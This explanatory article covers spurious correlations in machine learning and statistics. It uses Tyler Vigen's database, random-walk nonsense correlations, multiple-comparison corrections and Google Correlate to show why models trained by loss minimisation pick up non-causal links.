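# Spurious correlations in machine learning: how models learn links with no causal basis, and why they cannot detect them

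## What is a spurious correlation, and what does it mean for a model to learn one?

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between two quantities, neither of which causes the other. The two do rise and fall together, but changing one would not change the other. Such a link can arise by coincidence or because a third quantity influences both. Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer model to examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. Spurious correlations matter there because standard training rewards a model only for predicting well, so the model can use any quantity that tracks the right answer. Machine-learning researchers also use "spurious" in a slightly different sense, for links that hold in the data a model learned from but fail elsewhere.

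Tyler Vigen's website *Spurious correlations* is a large public collection of such links. Number 3,798 pairs Google searches for "zombies" with the number of athletes and sports competitors in Florida from 2004 to 2022. The job counts come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the search figures from Google Trends, which tracks a search term's popularity over time. *Dead Ringers* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.87 between them, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper is a spoof that a language model wrote for the site, credited to Hernandez, Thomas and Thornton. Its text is a string of zombie jokes, but the statistics are genuine.

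Suppose someone trains a model to predict the number of athletes from each year's search volume. The model would learn the rule "more zombie searches, more athletes", which would be fairly accurate for those nineteen years. Nothing in its training would show that zombies are unrelated to sport in Florida.

### Correlation, loss and cause

The search volume in this example is a feature, an input quantity that a model uses to make its prediction. The number of athletes is the target, the quantity the model has to predict. The usual measure of how closely the two move together is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

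$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of the feature and the target in year $i$, and the bars mark averages over all the years. Each term in the numerator is positive when both values are on the same side of their averages and negative when they are on opposite sides. The denominator rescales the sum so that $r$ falls between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the two quantities rise and fall together, and a value near −1 means one rises as the other falls. A value near 0 means they have little or no straight-line relation.

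The calculation is easy to follow in a related example, Vigen's *Spurious correlation #3,759*, which includes yearly figures. It compares worldwide searches for "zombies", measured on a relative scale, with McDonald's global revenue from 2005 to 2022. Searches rose from about 4 to 83 in 2013, then fell to 19.5 by 2022. Revenue rose from 19.1 billion dollars to 28.1 billion in 2013 and was 23.2 billion in 2022. In each of the eighteen years, the two series are either both above or both below their averages, and $r$ is 0.86.

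A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, for instance the square of the difference between the predicted and the true value. Standard training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, so that the average loss over the $n$ training examples is as low as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

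where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction and $\ell$ is the loss. In the McDonald's example, a model that ignores the searches can do no better than guess the average revenue every year, at an average squared error of about 7.2. The best straight line through the data predicts 20.4 billion dollars plus roughly 0.1 billion for each point of search volume, and its average squared error is about 1.9. The zombies have removed 74 per cent of the error, which is exactly $r^2$. So ERM will use them. Nothing in the formula refers to causes, and Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace part of the problem to this: the optimisation takes no account of which attributes are spurious, so a model will favour one that correlates strongly with the target and is easy to learn.

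Training data are the examples used to fit a model, and test data are examples held back to check the result. A test can fail to expose the zombie correlation as spurious. A line fitted only to the years 2005 to 2013 predicts McDonald's revenue for 2014 to 2022 with an average squared error of about 2.9, compared with 6.3 for guessing the earlier average. The line passes this test because Vigen's search picked out the pair for matching over the whole period, including the later years.

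More than half of that remaining error comes from 2020, when zombie searches went up and McDonald's revenue went down. This is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. A larger shift could occur in the Florida example. If a hit zombie series sent searches to a new peak, the model would predict a large increase in the number of athletes.

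This link differs from a causal one in what would happen under an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. On one view, a quantity causes another if intervening on the first also changes the second. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe this view as popular but still debated. If a million people were paid to search for "zombies" every morning, the number of athletes in Florida should stay the same. A confounder is a third variable that influences both of two correlated variables. A long economic boom would be a confounder of the Florida pair if it had put more athletes on payrolls and given people more leisure for horror films, though no one has shown that it did. Bell and Wang point out that models usually learn from a static snapshot of the world, where they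 cannot intervene, and this is a large part of why it is often impossible to tell from the data alone which links are causal.

### Where non-causal links come from

At least four mechanisms can make two quantities correlate without either causing the other. These mechanisms overlap, and several can contribute to the same correlation.

The simplest way to find a spurious correlation is to search for one. Vigen's database holds more than 25,000 variables, and his program compares each with all the others and keeps the pairs that correlate, a practice known as data dredging. With so many comparisons, some pairs will match by chance, especially when there are few data points. One match on his site links the popularity of the "fidget spinner" meme to the number of postmasters in North Dakota, using six data points from 2017 to 2022.

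Slow drift over time is another source of spurious correlations. Most yearly quantities change little from one year to the next, so their graphs tend to be smooth, and smooth curves resemble one another far more often than scattered points do. For example, searches for "cat memes" correlated with renewable energy production in Uruguay from 2004 to 2021. Vigen warns that simple significance tests treat each year as independent evidence, which makes such matches look more remarkable than they are.

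Spurious correlations can also come from confounders, which are factors that affect both variables. FlowingData's *Google Correlate lets you see how your data relates to search queries* (2011) describes a tool that let users compare their own data with search volumes. Annual rainfall in each US state correlated strongly with searches there for "disney vacation package". The article suggests that distance is more likely than rainfall to explain the searches. A state's location affects both its rainfall and how far its residents would have to travel, so rainfall and searches can correlate without rain causing the searches.

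The last source of spurious correlations is the way people put a dataset together. The standard example is a model that has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Photographers mostly find cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, so the colour of the ground predicts the animal in the collected pictures. A model can reach high accuracy by using the colour of the ground, but it will then tend to label a cow on sand as a camel. Ye, Zheng and colleagues trace many spurious correlations to this kind of selection. When one combination, such as cow with grass, makes up most of a dataset, mistakes on the rare combinations add little to the model's average error. Small datasets make the problem worse because several quite different rules may fit them equally well.

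The correlation between zombie searches and athletes most likely comes from comparing many series that drift over time. The zombie searches also correlate at 0.93 with the number of podiatrists in North Carolina, a closer fit than with the athletes, according to *The number of podiatrists in North Carolina correlates with*, another of Vigen's pages. Many unrelated series share the same shape of a rise, a peak and a long decline. Still, being in the collection does not prove that a link is non-causal. Vigen filters out obvious connections, such as the weather in neighbouring cities, but concedes that some real ones slip through.

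### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, finds that they describe the same basic problem as "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behaviour" or "confounders", often without defining these terms precisely. Strictly, a shortcut is a decision rule that exploits a spurious correlation, such as identifying an animal by the ground it stands on. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language.

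*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2026), a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, calls features spurious because they "tend to change with shifts in real-world data distributions". That is a claim about reliability, not causation. The formal definition in the 2024 survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues is also about reliability. Each training example has an input $x$, a class label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, a property of the input that is "non-predictive" of the label. A spurious correlation, written $\langle y, a \rangle$, is an association between the label and that attribute. The same attribute can also occur with another label $y'$, and a model that predicts $y$ from $a$ alone will then be wrong. For example, if $y$ is "cow", $a$ is a grassy background and $y'$ is "camel", the model will mistake a camel on grass for a cow.

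"Non-predictive" only makes sense in this definition if it refers to a wider range of conditions than the training data, and the definition does not specify which. In the training data, grass does predict cows, and a model would not learn to use it otherwise.

A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense but raise little concern by the machine-learning standard. Bell and Wang give an example. The phase of the moon influences both the tidal range, which is the difference between high and low water, and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and night-time brightness therefore correlate, but neither causes the other, since altering the tide would not directly change the light. A statistician would call the link spurious, yet it reflects a stable fact about nature, and a model that predicted changes in the tide from peak brightness at night might do reasonably well.

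Even when a link is causal, what a model learns about it can fail under new conditions. Bell and Wang mention that people in Montréal take their morning coffee outdoors more often as the weather warms, until every café table is full. The warmth presumably causes the outdoor coffee drinking, but a model fitted only to cool spring days would learn a steady increase and make very inaccurate predictions in July.

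Machine learning papers rarely use "spurious correlation" in its statistical sense. Bell and Wang searched for papers on spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and sorted the 287 relevant ones by the reason each gave for objecting to a correlation. Only 12 (4 per cent) used a causal definition. The others that gave a reason relied on one or more of four expectations about what a model should do.

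| Expectation | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | carry over to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | a human would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |

The counts depend on how the coders read each paper, and many papers state their reason only loosely, but 4 per cent is low enough that the share would still be small even if the coders had misread quite a few papers. The expectations can also conflict. Relevance, for instance, depends on the labels someone chose. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of a person holding up a fish, labelled only "tench". The person is irrelevant background for a model that must output "tench", but is a main part of what the photograph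 shows.

Generalisability, the most popular of the four, has the same gap as the formal definition, because researchers seldom specify which new conditions a correlation must survive. Bell and Wang observe that it cannot be required to survive all of them, since one can construct a dataset in which any given correlation fails. Even the moonlight rule would fail on a floodlit pier. They conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what the developer intended and is rarely a property of the data.

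That seems right for the machine-learning meaning, because "unreliable elsewhere" is meaningless until someone specifies where. It does not apply to the statistical meaning. More searches for zombies would almost certainly not bring more athletes to Florida, and that does not depend on what a developer intended. A developer who only wanted to fill in a missing value for 2011 might still find the searches a good enough guide.

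## Why do search volumes and occupation counts so often move together?

Search volumes and occupation counts correlate so often mainly because both drift slowly from year to year, and the usual significance test does not account for that drift. Number 1,862 in Vigen's *Spurious correlations*, a typical case, pairs the number of logisticians (people who organise the movement of goods) in the District of Columbia with Google searches for the exasperated phrase "I can't even".

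### How Google and the Bureau of Labor Statistics make the two series

Google Trends reports a phrase's relative share of searches, not the number of people who searched for it. Google takes a sample of searches, divides the number for the phrase by the number of all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the results so that the highest value is 100. One of Vigen's pages, *Popularity of the 'like a boss' meme correlates with*, carries a note that the shape of such a chart is accurate but "the actual numbers are meaningless". Rescaling doesn't affect a correlation, since multiplying a whole series by a constant leaves $r$ unchanged. Dividing by total searches can change the correlation, however. If a phrase attracts the same number of searches every year while total searches double, its score halves, and the series drifts downwards.

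The occupation counts come from a survey of employers that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs twice a year. Each round, or panel, covers about a sixth of the full sample, and the Bureau combines the latest six panels into every estimate. The May 2020 estimates, for example, used panels going back to November 2017, according to *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a chapter of the Bureau's methods handbook. The Bureau then scales the results to match recent employment totals from a separate count. Pooling three years of data reduces sampling error, especially for detailed occupations in small areas, such as logisticians in the District of Columbia.

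Pooling also smooths the series. The January 2017 version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the result as a "moving average staffing pattern" in which sudden changes show up gradually. Suppose one January, employers across the District replaced some clerks with logisticians. That May's estimate would combine one panel from after the change with five from before, so it would show about a sixth of the increase in logisticians. The next three May estimates would show a half, five-sixths and then all of it. A change at a single very large employer could show up late rather than gradually, because the Bureau surveys the largest establishments only once every three years.

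For this reason among others, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote that it "does not use or encourage the use of OES data for time-series analysis" (OES was the survey's name at the time). It also listed changes in occupation and industry codes, area boundaries and data collection methods, any of which can change a count even if no one is hired or dismissed. It has since made more changes, moving to new occupation codes between 2019 and 2021 and adopting a new, model-based estimation method in 2021. California EDD's *OEWS Wages* gives a similar warning about comparing years and mentions the same three-year pool. Vigen's chart runs from 2004 to 2022, so it spans these changes.

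### Steady trends

Pooling cannot be the main explanation, because searches for "I can't even" also correlate with many series that no one pools. *Google searches for 'i cant even' correlates with* lists yogurt consumption (0.94), wind power in New Zealand (0.93) and the popularity of the first name Lucy (0.95). It also lists many occupations, including hotel desk clerks in Oklahoma (0.93) and physical therapists in Michigan (0.92). These series most likely correlate with the searches because they all rose for much of the period. A series that fell can have an equally strong negative correlation, and the popularity of the name Lizbeth correlates with the searches at −0.94.

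In the simplest case, each series is a straight line plus some noise that is independent from year to year:

$$x_t = a + bt + e_t, \qquad y_t = c + dt + u_t$$

Without noise, any two sloping lines have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, however different their slopes. With noise, the correlation depends on how much of each series' variance comes from its line. Suppose both series rise each year by half the standard deviation of their noise (its typical distance from the average). The numbers 1 to 19 have a variance of 30, so over 19 years the variance of the line is 30 × 0.5² = 7.5 times the variance of the noise. The line then accounts for 88 per cent of the total variance, and the two series will have a correlation of about 0.88 even if their noise is unrelated. Over 38 years, the correlation would be 0.97.

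Over twenty years, the distance between Saturn and the Sun has a correlation of 0.89 with searches for "I can't even". Saturn takes about 29 years to complete an orbit, so in two decades its distance from the Sun goes through little more than one long rise. A confounder is hard to imagine, since no economic boom or internet fashion could affect the orbit. The two series share only a slow change over the same years.

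If the drift is a straight line, an analyst can simply fit a line to each series, subtract it, and correlate what is left. But the fitted trend has to have the right shape, and many series do not follow a fixed trend at all.

### Random walks

A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step:

$$X_k = X_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k$$

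Each step of a random walk, starting with $\varepsilon_1$, is part of every later value. If a government department opens an office in Washington and hires fifty logisticians, the count is fifty higher that year and, other things being equal, every year afterwards. A random walk has no built-in direction, yet its graph usually shows long climbs and declines that look like trends. Over a given period, two independent walks will often both climb, or one will climb while the other declines.

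In 1926, the British statistician G. Udny Yule published a paper on why we sometimes get "nonsense-correlations" between time series. His best-known example was a correlation of 0.95 between the share of marriages in England and Wales that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, from 1866 to 1911. Both had been falling for decades. Yule then made artificial series from random steps and found that their correlations varied far more than they would have if the observations had been independent.

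In 1974 the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that regression, which fits a line to predict one series from another, often finds a relation between independent random walks. They generated pairs of these walks, each fifty steps long, and applied the standard test for a relation. At the 5 per cent level, the test should give a false alarm for about one pair in twenty, but it did so for roughly three in four.

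Peter Phillips supplied the theory in 1986. The test uses the statistic

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, and a value of $t$ beyond about ±2 counts as significant. For independent observations of unrelated quantities, $r$ shrinks towards zero at just the rate needed to cancel the growing $\sqrt{n-2}$. Phillips proved that for independent random walks $r$ does not shrink, so $t$ grows without limit. A correlation of 0.49 gives a $t$ of 2.3 with 19 observations, 5.6 with 100 and 25 with 2,000. With enough data, the test will find a relation between almost any two random walks.

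How widely $r$ varies in the long run remained without an exact answer until 2017, when Philip Ernst, Larry Shepp and Abraham Wyner calculated it for two independent Wiener processes. A Wiener process, also known as Brownian motion, is what a random walk becomes when its steps are very small and very frequent. For two such paths $W_1$ and $W_2$ over a period of length 1, with averages $\bar W_1$ and $\bar W_2$, the correlation is

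$$r = \frac{\int_0^1 (W_1 - \bar W_1)(W_2 - \bar W_2)\,dt}{\sqrt{\int_0^1 (W_1 - \bar W_1)^2\,dt}\,\sqrt{\int_0^1 (W_2 - \bar W_2)^2\,dt}}$$

The correlation between two independent random walks averages zero, since positive and negative values are equally likely. Zhu and Xie (2026) recount in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* that its variance is 0.240522, so its standard deviation is about 0.49. A correlation of 0.5 between two such walks is therefore not unusual.

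A longer record does not make large chance correlations less likely. Douissi, Ernst and Viens (2025), in *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths*, attribute this to self-similarity. A thousand-year Wiener path, with its time axis compressed to one year and its height shrunk to match, has the same statistical properties as a one-year path. Rescaling does not change the correlation, so $r$ has the same distribution for both. The longer record contains longer climbs and declines, and their number does not increase enough for them to average out.

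Series that keep returning to a fixed average behave much better. The standard model is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

$$X_k = \alpha X_{k-1} + \varepsilon_k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the series is a random walk. With $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, each shock fades and the series is stationary, meaning its average and spread settle to constant values. For two independent stationary AR(1) series, *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1)* (Ernst and Huang, 2025) derives the exact distribution of $r$ and shows how quickly $\sqrt{n}\,r$, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution. The correlation therefore shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.

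It can shrink slowly, though. An approximation that goes back to the statistician M. S. Bartlett in 1935 gives the variance of $r$ for two independent AR(1) series with coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha\beta}$$

If both coefficients are 0.9, five hundred yearly values count as only about 52 independent ones. If either coefficient is zero, the second fraction equals 1 and all five hundred count. A similar rule holds for other kinds of smoothing, so the Bureau's pooling alone would do little to reduce the effective number of values if search volumes varied randomly from year to year. But the number falls sharply when both series are persistent, and search volumes usually are, because phrases tend to take years to spread and fade.

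Nineteen yearly values are too few to tell a random walk from an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9, or from a bent trend with noise. Ernst and Huang's theoretical work also leaves open the case where the coefficient approaches 1 as the record grows, which is the border between correlations that fade and those that do not.

### The logisticians example

*Logistical Lamentations* (Hoffman, Thompson and Turnbull, 2024) is another of the spoof papers that a language model wrote for Vigen's site. It reports a correlation of 0.921 for the logisticians, with a p-value below 0.01. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this large by chance if the two quantities are unrelated. Vigen's index of these papers, *spurious scholar*, also gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.803 to 0.970, a range calculated by a method meant to capture the true correlation 95 per cent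 of the time.

That interval matches a standard formula due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $r = 0.921$ and $n = 19$, the formula gives 0.803 and 0.970. The interval is therefore calculated as if the nineteen years from 2004 to 2022 were independent observations, and so is the p-value. With nineteen independent observations, the p-value would be about 2 in 100 million, far below the reported bound of 0.01.

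Vigen himself warns about this flaw. The arithmetic is correct, but the probability would apply only if each year's count of logisticians were drawn independently of the previous year's, which was never the case.

Each estimate pools three years of panels, so only seven of the nineteen (2004, 2007 and so on up to 2022) have no panels in common. With seven independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.003, more than a hundred thousand times larger than with nineteen. Seven is a crude figure because it doesn't account for how the searches behave or for any persistence in the real number of logisticians, which would remain even if the Bureau surveyed every employer every year.

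Now suppose instead that both series are random walks. The smallest correlation that counts as significant at the 5 per cent level is

$$c = \frac{t^*}{\sqrt{n-2+t^{*2}}}$$

where $t^*$ is the cut-off from Student's $t$ distribution. For nineteen observations $t^*$ is 2.11 and $c$ is about 0.46. That is less than one standard deviation of the correlation between independent Wiener processes, so a result that should occur in one unrelated pair out of twenty would occur in about two out of five.

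A correlation of 0.92 is still high for two unrelated random walks. A pair picked in advance would probably match that closely in a few cases in a hundred at most. Random drift therefore makes the match uncommon rather than almost impossible. Steady trends and data dredging explain most of the rest. Correlations around 0.9 are ordinary if both series have steady trends, as the matches with yogurt and Saturn suggest the searches do. Vigen also found this pair by data dredging rather than picking it in advance.

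The number of statisticians in Washington, D.C. has a correlation of 0.88 with searches for "cat memes", also over nineteen years, according to *The number of statisticians in Washington D.C. correlates with*.

### Other measures of correlation fail too

Pearson's $r$ measures only straight-line relations, and a few extreme values can dominate it. In two papers from November 2026, Liping Zhu and Zhongming Xie, statisticians at Renmin University of China, show that several obvious alternatives, though more general or more robust, do not avoid spurious correlation.

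Zhu and Xie studied distance correlation, which can pick up curved relations as well as straight ones. To calculate it, one writes down the distance between the values of the first series for every pair of years and does the same for the second series. One then adjusts each table of distances so that its rows and columns average zero. If $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the adjusted distances between years $i$ and $j$, the distance correlation $R_n$ is given by

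$$R_n^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

It lies between 0 and 1. For a whole population rather than a sample, it is zero only if the two quantities are independent, whereas Pearson's $r$ can be zero even when they are dependent.

They simulated 2,000 pairs of independent random walks at each of seven lengths. At 5,000 steps, the average distance correlation between the walks was 0.500, and 82 per cent of the pairs were above 0.3. The average for the individual steps of the same walks was only 0.025. The walks' average barely changed with length (0.510 at fifty steps), while the steps' average fell steadily from 0.244 at fifty steps. The steps' average is high for short walks because distance correlation cannot be negative, so chance deviations do not cancel out. By the same pattern, nineteen independent pairs of values would average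 about 0.4, so the measure would be of little use for a record as short as the logisticians', even without drift.

Distance correlation fails here because the two tables of distances resemble each other even though the walks are independent. In a random walk with steps of standard deviation 1, the expected distance between the values at times $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{2|i-j|/\pi}$, so in both series, years that are far apart tend to have values that are far apart. Zhu and Xie prove that the distance correlation settles into a fixed distribution spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, for any step distribution with mean zero and finite variance, but the average of 0.5 comes only from the simulations.

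A permutation test does not help either. It shuffles the years of one series many times and counts how often the shuffled series correlates with the other series at least as strongly as the real one does. Researchers like it because it needs no formula for the distribution of $r$. But shuffling destroys the drift, so the test compares a drifting series with versions that jump about at random, and the drifting one nearly always has the higher correlation. In 300 trials with independent random walks of 100 steps, the test gave false alarms in 94 per cent of trials at a nominal 5 per cent level. With 500 or 2,000 steps, it gave them in every trial. When applied to the steps instead of the walks, it gave them in about 5 per cent of trials, as it should.

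In their companion paper, *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) studied measures that use only the order of the values. Spearman's rho is Pearson's correlation calculated on the values' ranks. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of years and compares how often the two series moved in the same direction between those years with how often they moved in opposite directions. An extreme value has much less influence on either measure than on $r$.

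| Measure | Standard deviation, very long walks | Share of pairs beyond ±0.5, 2,000 steps | Usual 5% cut-off, 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's $r$ | 0.490 | 39.7% | 0.044 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.471 | 36.8% | 0.044 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.328 | 13.8% | 0.029 |

Kendall's tau is little safer than Spearman's rho for random walks. At 2,000 steps, the usual test gave false alarms in about 94 per cent of trials for tau and 95 per cent for rho. Tau looks safer because its values are smaller, but nearly all of that difference comes from its scale. Its standard deviation is about two-thirds of rho's for independent observations and 0.70 times rho's for random walks.

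Xie and Zhu also propose taking the cut-off from the random-walk distribution. In their simulations, this gave cut-offs of 0.813 for Spearman's rho and 0.597 for Kendall's tau, which brought the false-alarm rate back to between 4.7 and 5.6 per cent. However, the cut-offs do not fall as the record gets longer, so a real but moderate relation can go undetected no matter how long the record is. Xie and Zhu construct two walks in which each step of the second is an exact function of the matching step of the first, and the corrected tests detect the link no more often than they give false alarms. The cut-offs also assume that steps average zero, so they do not protect against false alarms when series have a steady trend.

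### Differencing, and what it throws away

The usual remedy is to correlate changes instead of levels. Differencing replaces each value by its change since the previous year:

$$\Delta x_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

Differencing a random walk recovers its independent steps, so the ordinary tests work again. In Xie and Zhu's simulations with 2,000 steps, the variance of Pearson's $r$ was 0.242 for the levels and less than 0.001 for the steps. Differencing also turns a straight-line trend into a constant, which has no effect on a correlation. It usually weakens a curved trend but cannot remove it.

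One test is whether the number of logisticians rose by more than usual in years when searches did. Nineteen yearly values give eighteen changes in each series, and the correlation between the two sets of changes would have to exceed about 0.47 to be statistically significant. A weaker correlation would leave little to explain.

The Bureau's pooling complicates the calculation. Each new estimate adds two panels, drops the two oldest, and keeps the other four. Leaving aside the adjustment to current employment totals, the change from one estimate to the next is therefore the difference between the newest panels and those from three years earlier, divided by three. Successive changes still overlap, and they would have a correlation of about 0.67 if the true count were a random walk. Taking differences between estimates three years apart would avoid the overlap but leave only six differences.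 A change of occupation codes can also shift the level permanently, which produces a single extreme value in the differences. With so few points, that value can determine the result.

Differencing also changes what a test measures. Zhu and Xie note that a test on the increments answers a different question from a test on the levels, unless the model of the data connects the two. Two series can be closely related over decades even if their yearly changes are barely related, and differencing then discards most of the evidence for the relationship.

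Econometricians call such a tie cointegration, a concept that Granger and Robert Engle developed in a paper of 1987. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders like a random walk but some combination of them does not:

$$y_t = \beta x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t \text{ stationary}$$

For example, the price of gold in London and its price in New York can each end up almost anywhere over twenty years, but the gap between them stays small. If it grew, traders would buy in the cheaper city and sell in the more expensive one.

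Differencing can hide a real relation. Suppose $x$ is a random walk with steps of standard deviation 1, $\beta$ is 1, and $u$ is independent noise with standard deviation 3. The yearly changes are then $\Delta y_t = \Delta x_t + \Delta u_t$. The first term has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 18, so the correlation between the changes in $x$ and $y$ is $1/\sqrt{19}$, or about 0.23. With eighteen changes, a researcher would usually fail to detect the relation. Over 600 years, the levels of $x$ would typically have a variance of about 100, against 9 for the noise. The correlation between the levels of $x$ and $y$ would then be about 0.96 and, unlike a nonsense correlation, would reflect a real and lasting relation.

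Since a high correlation between levels can mean either, Engle and Granger proposed looking at what is left over. One fits a line that predicts $y$ from $x$ and tests whether the errors keep returning to zero or wander off. The test needs stricter cut-offs than usual, because fitting the line has already made the errors as small as possible. If the series pass, an error-correction model can use the changes and the levels together:

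$$\Delta y_t = \gamma\,(y_{t-1} - \beta x_{t-1}) + \delta\,\Delta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

When $\gamma$ is negative, a value of $y$ that is too high relative to the other series tends to fall the following year. Plain differencing omits the first term.

With only nineteen smoothed values, the cointegration test would have very little power and could hardly distinguish residuals that return slowly to zero from residuals that never return. Even a clear result would not establish a cause. The numbers of dentists and dental hygienists in a growing city may be cointegrated because both follow the city's population, but a ban on hiring hygienists might not change the number of dentists by the amount predicted from the fitted line.

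## How many false matches does a search through many variables produce?

Drift makes high correlations common, but a large enough search will find them even among series that do not drift. If every series in Tyler Vigen's database were nineteen random numbers, the closest match to any one of them would typically have a correlation of about 0.78. The most closely matched pair in the whole database would reach about 0.93.

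### What chance alone produces

Vigen compares all 25,237 of his variables with one another, and on *Spurious correlations* he puts the total at 636,906,169 calculations. That is 25,237 squared, which includes every pair twice and every variable's comparison with itself. The number of distinct pairs is

$$\frac{25{,}237 \times 25{,}236}{2} = 318{,}440{,}466$$

How closely the best of these would match by chance follows from the geometry of correlation. Take a series of $n$ values, subtract its average and rescale it to length 1. It is now a point on a sphere in $n-1$ dimensions, and the correlation between two series is the cosine of the angle between their points. If the values are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the second point is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere. The probability density of $r$ is then the share of the surface that lies at each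 angle:

$$f(r) = \frac{(1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}}{B\!\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{n-2}{2}\right)}$$

The denominator, a value of the beta function, only makes the total probability equal 1. For nineteen observations, the denominator is 0.617 and the exponent is 7.5.

Integrating the density from 0.78 to 1 gives a probability of 4.1 in 100,000, so among 25,236 candidates, the expected number that match a given series above 0.78 is 1.03. The probability of a match above 0.93 is 4.1 in a billion, so the expected number among all 318 million pairs is 1.3.

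If someone had instead picked a single pair before looking at the data, a correlation of 0.46 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance would produce one above 0.78 only about once in 24,000 attempts. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer records. Its last two columns give the correlation that one unrelated match should exceed.

| Observations | 5% cut-off for one planned test | Best match to one series | Best match among all pairs |
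|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.993 | 0.9999 |
| 19 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Vigen's match between fidget spinners and North Dakota's postmasters rests on six observations, so even a near-perfect correlation would have been unremarkable.

Selection alone cannot explain Vigen's results, though. In his data, searches for "I can't even" correlate at 0.92 or more with at least five other variables. If the series were independent noise over nineteen years, the expected number of such matches would be about 0.0003. Vigen's search finds so many because the series drift over time.

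### Correcting for the number of comparisons

If none of Vigen's pairs were related, a test at the 5 per cent level would still give about 16 million false alarms. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold $\alpha$ by the number of comparisons $m$. The probability of even one false alarm is then at most

$$m \times \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha$$

This holds even when the comparisons overlap, as they do here because every series appears in thousands of pairs. For Vigen's search, the threshold falls to 1.6 in 10 billion. With nineteen independent observations, only a correlation above 0.957 or below −0.957 meets it.

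The logisticians' correlation of 0.921 misses that cut-off. Its p-value is about 2 in 100 million, but a database of pure noise this size should contain about seven pairs that match at least as closely. Whether a correlation passes also depends on which comparisons count as part of the search. Zombie searches and Florida athletes have a correlation of 0.87. If Vigen had compared his other variables only with the athletes, the cut-off would have been 0.86 and this correlation would have just passed, but it fails for the search he actually ran.

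Bonferroni is strict, and a real but moderate link can easily miss the threshold. In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. An analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share. The analyst then accepts the $k$ smallest.

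Both methods correct for the number of comparisons but not for the similarity between one year's value and the next. They rely on the original p-values, so if a test understates the probability of a chance match between two drifting series, the corrected result will too. A public search tool let people see how large that error can be.

### Random numbers in Google Correlate

Google Correlate, the tool that matched rainfall with searches for Disney holidays, launched in 2011 and has since closed. It compared an uploaded series with every query in its database. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) presents it as a way to select queries automatically, with no prior knowledge of which ones should be relevant. Users could also draw a curve by hand. *Google Correlate(TM)*, by Hai-Jew, describes a drawn curve that peaked around 2006. The tool returned "ruby rails",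 presumably searches for the programming framework Ruby on Rails.

Some matches made obvious sense. Google (2012) reported that American data on patients with nosebleeds matched searches for "bloody snot" and searches about static electricity and dry skin. Dry winter air would explain all of these.

*Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (2023) tested Google Correlate with series that could not have a real link to anything. The study generated about 500 random series of each of six kinds, uploaded them and recorded the closest matches. The tool hid any correlation below 0.6, but 99 per cent of the random walks, each 630 weeks long, had at least one match above that. Their best matches averaged 0.87, and the highest was 0.98.

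Nearly all of these matches would have passed a Bonferroni correction. Even for a search through 50 million queries, the correlation cut-off for 630 independent weeks is only about 0.24. Independent random walks often have correlations beyond ±0.5, so a search through millions of drifting series is almost certain to find matches above the cut-off.

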